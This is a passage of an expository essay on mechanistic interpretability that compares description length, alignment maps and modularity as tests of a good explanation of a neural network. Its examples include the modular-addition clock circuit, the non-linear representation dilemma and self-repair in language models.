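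Description length can be a better guide than sparsity, which researchers often use as a stand-in for interpretability. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, are each present half the time. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is sparser, with 0.75 active features on average instead of 1, but its code is longer, at 2.43 bits instead of 2. Minimising description length therefore selects the two-feature version, which is the more natural choice.

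Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits from the data set, while the narrowest learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description fell in between and learned pen strokes, which many digits share.

### Addition modulo 113

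A trained network gives a fuller test of how short an explanation can be. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the remainder is 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

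The reported layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights, which take 7.25 million bits at 32 bits each. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a table of the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The network therefore takes more than 80 times as many bits as the table.

Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Adding the angles gives 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, and combines them using identities such as

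cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

One circle isn't enough, because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, answers close to the correct one also get high scores. On the circle just described, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. If we weight them equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59. The whole algorithm fits in one line:

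score of c = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where the αₖ are five fitted weights. Storing the five frequencies and the five weights takes fewer than 200 bits, plus the formula itself.

| Description | Length | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | 7.25 million bits | Every intervention, exactly |
| Table of answers | About 87,000 bits | The final answers |
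| "Add and take the remainder" | One line | The final answers |
| Five-frequency formula | One line and ten numbers | The final answers, most of the variation in the scores, and the effects of removing frequencies |

"Add and take the remainder" is the shortest description of the network's final answers. The trigonometric formula is worth its extra length because it also describes the inside of the network. It explains 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harmful.

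However, the formula is far from exact. Listing all 113³ (about 1.44 million) scores at 32 bits each takes 46 million bits. Explaining 95% of the variance saves only about two bits per score, so the formula and its corrections would take roughly 43 million bits. The network's own weights reproduce every score exactly and take only 7.25 million. If we require exact scores, the two-part code is therefore shorter with a copy of the network than with the formula. Queloz and Beckmann allow for giving the model's length extra weight, but a bit of model would have to count about six times as much as a bit of correction before the formula scored better. If we require only the right answer, or scores within a stated error, the formula gives a much shorter code.

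Later work has shown that not all networks do modular addition this way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts the "clock" circuit, which adds angles as above, with a "pizza" circuit that other researchers found in 2023, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use a few frequencies, while one-layer networks without attention use about half as many as there are numbers. For 113 numbers that would be 56 frequencies, so the same task can need a much longer formula in a different architecture.

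Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the transformer's main ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues identified this gap and studied the step in a related network that adds modulo 59 using the pizza method. They found that each unit in the layer in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), the quantity the network needs. The approximation is off by 3% to 5%.

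Even so, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in this network's scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate for cases that the pizza method handles poorly. So a one-line formula can fit the scores almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces them.

### Short descriptions that don't explain

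A description of a network can be short and accurate without explaining anything about how the network responds to its inputs. For example, before training, a network's weights are usually random numbers that a computer generates from a single starting number, called a seed. A transformer of the size that Nanda and colleagues used has 7.25 million bits of weights, but we can recover all of them from the seed and a few lines of code, perhaps 2,000 bits in all. We can then rebuild the network and predict any intervention without error.

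The same is true of a trained network if we have its training script, data and seed. For modular addition, a computer can generate the data from the rule, so a script of a hundred lines, or around 30,000 bits, would probably be enough. If the software and hardware repeat the run exactly, this description is as accurate as the copy and more than 200 times shorter. It is also shorter than the table of answers. But Nanda and colleagues had their script before they began, and they didn't learn about the circles from it.

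Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out the same contrast. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They say that we undeniably understand the code, but that nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They recommend studying how networks learn, because we can use the code to answer other what-if questions, such as what would happen if we changed the training method. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that their networks suddenly started to generalise only if training included some pressure against large weights or a similar constraint. The code is a good starting point for explaining how the network came to be, but it explains poorly how the trained network works.

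In one of Queloz and Beckmann's simpler cases, a stenographer could shorten Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would learn only about the notation, not the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the same data can be compressible for different reasons, so we have to ask what structure a compression exploits.

They also discuss the Sheffer stroke, an operation meaning "not both" that can replace all the usual connectives of logic. A language with one connective is simpler than one with five, but ordinary statements are longer in it. The XNOR gate (the biconditional in logic) takes 11 strokes in the version they print. Our three-gate circuit takes 143 strokes when written as one formula by substituting that version into itself.

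One thing the seed and the script lack is speed. To answer a question from the script, we first have to repeat the training, which here takes 40,000 passes through the data. We could require an explanation to produce its answers within a limited computing time. Yip and colleagues use a related standard, which is how long an explanation takes to check. Running their ReLU layer on all 3,481 inputs takes around 228 million multiplications, and they think this provides no understanding of how the layer works. Their integral lets them bound the layer's error with work that grows only in proportion to the number of weights, of which the layer's output side has about 65,000. The bound is loose, showing only that the error is below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when it is actually 3% to 5%.

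A time limit excludes the training script, and a length limit excludes the copy. But the seed of a random network passes both tests, because it is short and generates the weights quickly. To exclude the seed, we also need to require an explanation to have variables we can use. No part of the seed corresponds to a particular unit, and changing one digit changes all the weights. We can study a unit only after using the seed to rebuild the network, which gives us the copy again.

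| Description | Short | Quick to use | Has variables that match parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training script, data and seed | Yes, for modular addition | No | No |
| Seed of a random network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five-frequency formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, approximately |

The formula's variables are the positions on the five circles. To use them in an intervention, we also need an alignment map that specifies which internal states represent which positions. The lengths given above don't include the length of this map.

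Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, meaning that we should be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the results. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, so nobody could use it if the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active. A code can be short without having this property. For example, a zip file is short because its parts depend on each other, so we usually can't read any part without decoding what came before.

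### Can a capable network be compressed at all?

Modular addition has a simple rule, but much of what people want networks to do may not. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that explaining large models through their internal mechanisms is probably hopeless for this reason. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the weights. They suggest that if this were possible, we could have built a far smaller model in the first place.

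They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

Lillicrap and Kording give reasons why an accurate explanation of a network might have to be long. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Much of what people know also consists of separate facts that can't be worked out from one another, and a network that reproduces this knowledge has to store them. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song.

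This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a large model does. It is weaker as an argument about size, because a large network can compute a simple function. The modular-addition network had 227,000 weights, but its task can be stated in one line. Lillicrap and Kording themselves report that researchers have compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters, though they add that people can't make sense of the compressed versions.

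We may also fail to find a short description because we are describing the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. When researchers analysed such networks using the waves that work for addition, they found nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does.

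We can also explain one behaviour at a time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism to do ordinary sums and to find the month six months after August or the day five days after Wednesday. Like the modular-addition network, it represents numbers on circles, here with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This explanation is short because it ignores almost everything else the model can do. Hinton's remark doesn't rule out such explanations, since a task with no simple rule may still have parts that follow one. But explaining thousands of behaviours separately would produce a very long list, and some behaviours may have no short explanation.

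Another reply is to accept some error and state how much. Lillicrap and Kording allow that approximate descriptions can be useful, but doubt that they could perform a complex task. A description doesn't have to perform the task if we use it to understand a network that already does. The five-frequency formula doesn't account for 5% of the variance in the scores, but it is still the most informative short description of that network.

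However, the AI Frontiers commentary argues that compression loses edge cases, which are often where the risks lie. The two-part code penalizes such omissions only slightly. If an explanation is right in all but one of a million cases, identifying the exception adds only about 20 bits to the code, even if the network does something dangerous in that case.

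## The map from network to explanation, and what it costs

The two-part code charges for a model and its errors but not for an alignment map, so we can make a model look shorter by moving its complexity into the map. A full bill has three parts. If H is the high-level model, τ is the map and D is the outcomes of a set of interventions, the total is

L(H) + L(τ) + L(D | H, τ).

For the small network, the XNOR circuit takes about 30 bits, with four for each gate's truth table and three to name each of the gates' six inputs. The map takes about 22 more. It uses two bits for each of the eight hidden units, to record whether the unit belongs to B₁, B₂ or neither. Each pair of units has three settings that occur, and the map uses one bit per setting to record whether it counts as a match. There are no errors on the 4,608 interchange interventions, so the total is 52 bits. The copy takes 72 bits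 and needs no map, because each of its variables stands for itself. With the map included, the circuit is still shorter than the copy, but by 20 bits instead of 42.

The map can also contain nearly all the computation. Consider a model with a single variable, B, between the input and the answer, and the rule that the answer equals B. The map sets B to 1 whenever the first hidden layer is in a state that leads the network to output "yes". If we transplant the whole first hidden layer from a source run into another run, the network gives the source run's answer, as the model predicts, in all 256 pairings. The model is only a few bits long, but to apply the map we have to work out which answer each state leads to, and that takes the 20 weights above the first hidden layer, or 40 bits. The same model fits any network that answers yes or no, and for a large language model the map would contain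 most of the weights.

### Why the map belongs in the bill

Someone who has the circuit but not the map can't use it to experiment on the network. They can predict what would happen if the first pair matched, but they can't test the prediction, because they don't know whether to change h₁, k₃ or some combination of units.

The map for the small network is short because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights by hand. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't match the circuit's variables to groups of individual units. Geiger and colleagues report finding a match after rotating the space of a layer's values, which means replacing the units' values with an equal number of weighted sums of them. A rotation of a layer with 16 units has 120 free numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 3,840 bits, or 128 times the length of the circuit. Rounding the numbers would shorten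 the map, but it would probably still be much longer than the circuit.

Researchers often find alignment maps by distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs under intervention match the high-level model's predictions. The more flexible the map, the less we learn about the network from a match. A thermometer is different, because we can calibrate it without knowing what the ideal gas law predicts for the next experiment. So although nobody adds a thermometer's blueprint to the length of the gas law, it doesn't follow that we can leave the map out of the length of the explanation, even if a computer stores the map and a person thinks only about the circuit.

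### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that we learn almost nothing from a match between a network and an algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. Their maps first apply an invertible function φ, which turns the values in a layer into an equal number of new coordinates, and then assign each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. To intervene, we apply φ, replace some coordinates with their values from another run, and apply the inverse of φ to return to a layer state.

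Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads the network to give it.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
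5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. Each such algorithm has a map that gives an IIA of 100%, even when we intervene on several variables at once.

The proof constructs φ in two stages. It first defines φ on the states that the layer can be in before anyone intervenes on it, giving each state a code that differs from every other state's code in every coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole state and recover any value the algorithm would have computed by that point.

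The second stage deals with transplants, which put one coordinate of the source's code into the base's code. The result is usually a combination that no ordinary run produces. φ must pair this combination with some state of the layer, and we can choose any unused state that leads the network to give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption, together with the fact that small changes to a state have small effects on the output, guarantees that there are uncountably many such states. There are only countably many combinations, so each can have its own state.

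The map therefore has the algorithm's answers built into it. For a network with 16 inputs and an algorithm with two variables in one layer, there are 4,096 ways to choose a base and two sources. Only 16 of these leave the run unchanged, so φ must specify a suitable state for each of the other 4,080. A program could generate these states instead of listing them, but it would have to contain the algorithm. The explanation would then include the algorithm twice, once as the model and once inside the map.

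Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. But the small network in our running example doesn't. Its first hidden layer is all zeros for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0. Suppose an algorithm stores x₁ in a variable and makes its comparisons afterwards. If the base is 0, 0, 0, 0, taking x₁ from the source 1, 1, 0, 0 should change the answer to "no", while taking it from 0, 0, 0, 0 should leave the answer at "yes". Both sources put the layer in the same state, so no map for that layer can get both cases right. If a network discards information, there may therefore be no map to an algorithm that needs it later.

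Where the theorem does apply, every correct algorithm can score 100% on interventional accuracy, so that score can't help us choose between them. The exact copy showed that an explanation can score 100% and still be too long. The theorem shows that, if we can choose the map freely, a short explanation can also score 100% while having little to do with how the network works.

### What happens when researchers train the maps

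The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network. So they also trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA on held-out cases.

Their first task was hierarchical equality again, with each item a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to more than 99% accuracy, then tried to align it with three algorithms. The first computes both equalities and compares them, like our XNOR circuit. The second computes only the first pair's equality as a separate step. The third stores the first item and does everything else at the end.

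The simplest of the three kinds of map used individual units and generally did worst. Linear maps, which can rotate a layer, worked well for the first two algorithms in the early layers but much less well in the third layer. Researchers would normally use this pattern to infer where the network stores the equalities. But the pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, which scored close to 100% in every layer. These maps were reversible neural networks with ten layers, so they were deeper than the network they were meant to help explain.

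The algorithm that stores the first item stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps, since the layers seem to contain the first item. Geiger and colleagues take the failure as a sign that such maps are hard to learn, but it happened only with this algorithm.

With the most complex map, the algorithm that computes both equalities reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network can't do the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption. The high score is possible because each intervention writes a new state into the layer, and training the map determines what that state is.

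Scores were even higher for language models. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. They tested it on the Pythia family of language models. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

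The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right around step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing any interpretability method by comparing its results with those on random networks. The eight-layer map fails this test because its score is the same whether or not the model has learned anything. The linear map does much better because its score depends on what the model learned, though this doesn't prove that the map is correct.

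Sutter and colleagues conclude that we face a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if we allow any map, we have no principled way to trade its complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who study probes had a similar debate around 2020, and some proposed using description length.

The three-part bill applies the same idea to alignment maps, but it doesn't always favour simple ones. Suppose a linear map correctly predicts 90% of yes-or-no outcomes. Correcting the errors takes about 0.47 bits per outcome, averaged over all outcomes. A non-linear map that eliminates the errors but takes 50,000 more bits to describe would give a lower total after about 107,000 outcomes. This seems fair if the map continues to work on new cases. In one of the experiments with names, though, the learned map had a low IIA when the test sentences used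 names missing from its training data, so the number of bits needed for corrections would keep growing.

### Should we allow only linear maps?

The theorem's construction doesn't work if φ has to be linear. There is also a reason to expect linear maps to pick out information the network uses. Units in most networks begin by taking weighted sums, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for the next layer to use.

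Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and truthfulness. They know of no one who has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But the researchers in those studies assumed linearity from the start, so they would probably have missed one.

Researchers have found non-linear representations in smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the list by the vector's order of magnitude. No linear map can separate symbol from position when the same symbol appears in several positions, because all of that symbol's vectors lie on the same line. For a model trained on the board game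 Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear representation of the board, but later work found a linear one.

Even linear maps can do some of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a linear map exceeded the network's own accuracy. They feel that their results favour linear representations but say they can't justify this formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

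Linearity is also a poor measure of a map's complexity. A rotation of a layer with 1,000 units is a linear map with 499,500 free parameters. We can state most of the rule that direction gives the symbol and magnitude gives the position in one sentence, even though it is non-linear. Linear maps are a sensible default because of their results on random networks, but it would be a mistake to reject a short map just because it is non-linear.

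### Accepting the map but not the explanation

Geiger and colleagues reply differently to the theorem. They can accept that the network implements every algorithm for which there is a suitable map, because they don't think every true claim about implementation is deeply explanatory.

The paper connects the theorem to an older debate about what it is to implement a computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on simple accounts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this result by requiring the computation to match the system's causal structure. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough on its own.

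In one of their examples, a circuit solves hierarchical equality in a single step. A variable D₂ computes the answer from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. No variable records whether the second pair matches. We can still map this circuit onto our three-gate circuit by letting B₁ equal D₁ and defining B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂. To set B₁ to 1, we hold D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s rule with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs. With interventions like these, the one-step circuit behaves exactly as the three-gate circuit predicts.

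Many people would say the one-step circuit doesn't really compare the two pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation. The map gives us complete control over the circuit for every question we can pose in terms of the three-gate model, which is all that a minimal interventionist account requires. They look for the missing explanatory value in how well an explanation predicts behaviour in new situations, and they expect maps that suit the way a system works to predict better.

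If we reply this way, we concede that accuracy under intervention isn't enough for a good explanation. The example also shows a limit of the three-part bit count, which barely penalizes the map because it needs only one extra gate. The problem seems to be that we have to rewrite the rule for D₂ to change B₁.

### Does the full bill leave one winner?

Even if we count every bit, several explanations may still tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched some very small networks for every explanation that would pass the usual tests. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

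They searched in two ways. In the first, they deleted different parts of the network and found 85 subnetworks that could still compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining unit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives only 25, which doesn't match the text.)

The second search started with two algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The search found 159 maps with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. It could have included 54 other formulas for XOR of similar depth.

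The numbers grew rapidly with network size. Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five units and excluded networks where they found no explanation.

| Search | Median number of explanations, width 2 | Median number, width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subnetwork, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

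Some of these explanations don't really conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network passes a value unchanged from one layer to the next, intervening on the value in either layer has the same effect, so explanations that place it in different layers can both be correct. Explanations that propose different algorithms are harder to reconcile.

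Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Some explanations will inevitably tie for length, because naming any unit in a layer takes the same number of bits. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

When explanations are this small, which one is shorter can depend on the language we use to describe them. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the first XOR algorithm takes four gates and the second takes five. If we add a gate for "this input but not that one", each takes three. A difference of one gate is therefore weak evidence about what the network does.

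Méloux and colleagues consider two options. We could accept several explanations as long as each helps us predict and control the network. Or we could adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network. That requirement would probably eliminate some of the 85 subnetworks, which only had to work after the other parts had been removed. But an explanation that has to account for more of the network will usually be longer.

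## Modularity: explanations made of separable parts

The three-part bit count leaves out modularity, the property that someone can change one mechanism of a model without changing the others.

*Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) treats each equation in a causal model as a separate mechanism. An intervention that sets a variable breaks the equation for that variable and leaves the other equations intact. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) calls these interventions "arrow-breaking" because they cut the arrows from a variable's usual causes to the variable.

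Hausman and Woodward use modularity to defend the causal Markov condition. Roughly, once we know a variable's direct causes, also knowing its value helps us predict only its effects. They argue that this condition is implicit in the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. According to the 2006 comment, their argument is invalid as it stands and supports only a weaker conclusion. But modularity is useful whether or not that argument works. If pressing a switch also rewired the lamp, we couldn't work out what the switch does from how the lamp responds to current.

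### What separate mechanisms save

Each gate in the three-gate circuit has a truth table with four rows, which makes 12 rows in all. We can leave each gate alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1, so there are 27 combinations. With 16 possible inputs, that makes 432 cases, and we can predict the outcome of every one from the 12 rows. A table that lists the outcome of each case directly needs 432 rows.

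For a circuit of n two-input gates, the gates' separate tables have 4n rows in total, while the joint table has 3ⁿ rows for each input. With 20 gates, that is 80 rows compared with about 3.5 billion for each input.

Someone might find a short program that generates the joint table, but separate mechanisms are also easier to revise. Suppose we replace the last gate with one that outputs 1 when its inputs differ. With separate mechanisms, we rewrite that gate's four rows and keep the other eight. In the joint table, the answer changes in all 144 rows where no intervention fixes the last gate's output.

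We get the same saving when mechanisms are probabilistic. Under the usual definition of a causal Bayesian network, we calculate the result of any intervention by multiplying together the probabilities that the mechanisms give, leaving out the mechanisms of the variables we set. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* that this definition is equivalent to one based on modularity.

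This assumes that the mechanisms are independent. If holding B₁ at 0 turned the last gate into an AND gate, the 12 rows would give some wrong answers, and we would need extra rows for each such interaction.

### Two circuits that answer the same questions

Geiger and colleagues call the three-gate circuit M and the one-step circuit M\*. In M\*, D₂ computes the answer. The map sets B₁ to D₁ and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂.

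Setting B₁ to 0 means treating the first pair as different, whatever the input. In M, we overwrite one gate. In M\*, we have to hold D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new rule, which outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. (The paper's text instead holds D₁ at 1 and has D₂ check for a match, but that sets B₁ to 1.) On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both circuits normally output 1, meaning "yes". After the intervention, both output 0, meaning "no", because the last gate of M compares 0 with 1, and D₂ in M\* outputs 0 when A₃ and A₄ match.

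| Intervention in M | D₁ in M\* | D₂ in M\* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if A₁ and A₂ match | The answer, from all four inputs |
| B₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ |
| B₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 if A₃ and A₄ match |
| B₂ = 0 | 1 if A₁ and A₂ match | 1 if A₁ and A₂ differ |
| B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recipe for B₁ also depends on what we have done to B₂. If we haven't touched B₂, setting B₁ to 0 makes D₂ compare A₃ with A₄. If we have already set B₂ to 0, setting B₁ to 0 makes D₂ a constant. Geiger and colleagues point out this complication and define the translated interventions so that their order doesn't affect the result.

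These operations give us control that is modular in terms of M's variables, because setting B₁ doesn't change the rule for B₂, but not in terms of M\*'s parts, because one change to M can mean replacing two rules in M\*.

The reverse is also true. If we hold D₁ at 0 in M\*, the answer doesn't change, because nothing uses D₁. To reproduce this in M, we would have to hold B₁ at 0 and make B₂ depend on all four inputs, so that it always cancelled the change. Each circuit is modular only in its own variables, so we can't tell from the equations alone which one better explains a given system.

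To choose between M and M\*, we have to look at which changes are simple in the system itself. In the small network, holding h₁ and h₂ at 0 changed the answer on the input 1, 0, 1, 0 from "yes" to "no", and every other unit kept its rule. If the network worked like M\*, overwriting the units that record the first comparison would have made no difference. M is therefore the better explanation of this network, even though someone with a translation could get the same predictions from M\*.

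The difference also matters to anyone who wants to change the system. Suppose we want it to count the first pair as a match when the items differ. In M, we rewrite one four-row truth table. In M\*, we rewrite the four rows for D₁ and all 16 rows for D₂. So two models can support the same predictions while one explains the system better, because it shows which parts we can change separately.

### The copy is modular too

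An exact copy of the network is modular, because changing the rule for h₃ leaves the rules for the other eight units unchanged. The copy's 36 weights can also be used to compute the answers to all 104,976 questions, which a table would have to list one by one. Modularity explains why the copy is better than the table, but not why the circuit seems better than the copy.

That also requires the parts to be few and separately meaningful. The circuit has three mechanisms and the copy has nine. Each of the circuit's first two gates computes whether a pair matches. The copy's unit h₁ detects only whether the first pair is 1, 0, so we also need h₂ to find out whether the items match. A language model has billions of weights that we can change one at a time, but for almost all of them, we couldn't say what the weight does without mentioning many others.

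"Separately meaningful" is much vaguer than "modular", and whether a part qualifies may depend on who is asking. But the term has at least one fairly definite requirement, that we should be able to say what a part contributes without first describing the rest of the system.

### Parts that are bolted together

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is that we could replace the law for one effect while every other law stayed the same, which is close to the definition used here. She sees no reason to assume that this is always possible, but doesn't argue the point in that paper. She argues against the second, which is that every effect has its own cause that we could use to change it without directly changing any other effect.

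Cartwright's main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. This releases a lever, which pushes up the rack and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it has to move as the lever does, and no separate cause can move only the rack. She argues that counting the bolt as such a cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a working toaster.

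She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, we would have to say either that nobody could build such a device or that its steps don't cause one another. Both conclusions seem wrong to her. She also finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C comes about rather than on the relation between C and E.

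Hausman and Woodward restate their argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), acknowledging that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in it. They remain unpersuaded by some of her criticisms.

Networks avoid part of this problem, because anyone with the file can replace the rule for any unit. But if we can change only the inputs, the small network has parts that behave as though they were bolted together. Both h₁ and h₂ depend on x₁ and x₂, neither has an input of its own, and no input makes both of them 1. Overwriting the units is like taking out the toaster's bolts. (Cartwright's formal discussion covers only linear systems, so this comparison is informal.)

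The toaster is a good reason not to require every explanation to be modular, since the lever surely explains why the rack went up. But when parts are bolted together, the explanation lets us answer fewer what-if questions. We can't tell from the working toaster what would happen if the lever moved and the rack didn't. To find out, we have to take the toaster apart, and then we are partly explaining a different machine.

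### When other parts compensate

Even if we can remove a part cleanly, the result may mislead us about what that part does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes self-repair in language models, in which other components make up for one that researchers have removed.

They illustrate it with a very small causal model. A component x passes on a value u, and the output is

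y = x + f(x, u),

where f is a backup. The backup is 0 as long as x equals u, and switches to u otherwise. Here is what happens if u is 5:

| Intervention | x | Backup | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove x | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the backup | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set x to 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Removing x has no total effect, although x supplied the whole output in the undisturbed run. If we hold the backup at its original value of 0, removing x reduces the output from 5 to 0. Someone who removed only one part at a time would conclude that neither x nor the backup mattered.

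McGrath and colleagues call simple circuits like this "surprisingly good models" of what they observed in real language models. They also describe erasure, where f is −x, so a later component cancels whatever x contributes. As before, removing x doesn't change the output, but here the output is always 0.

Self-repair doesn't violate modularity as Hausman and Woodward define it. Removing x leaves the backup's rule unchanged, and the backup switches on by following that rule. But self-repair does mean that we can't learn what a part does by removing it and looking at the output. An explanation that included x but left out the backup would be accurate for the undisturbed network but would wrongly predict an output of 0 when someone removed x.

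We can detect a backup by removing parts in combination, but 20 parts have about a million combinations, and a language model has far more than 20 parts. Partial changes can also help. In this example, setting x to 3 shows that x matters, even though removing x doesn't show it.

### Looking for separable parts in the weights

The units of a trained network are separate mechanisms, but usually not the ones we want. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, say that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, with parts that each do several unrelated jobs. They propose splitting up the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition or APD, looks for components that meet three conditions:

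- faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights;
- minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input;
- simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

They base these conditions on the minimum description length principle.

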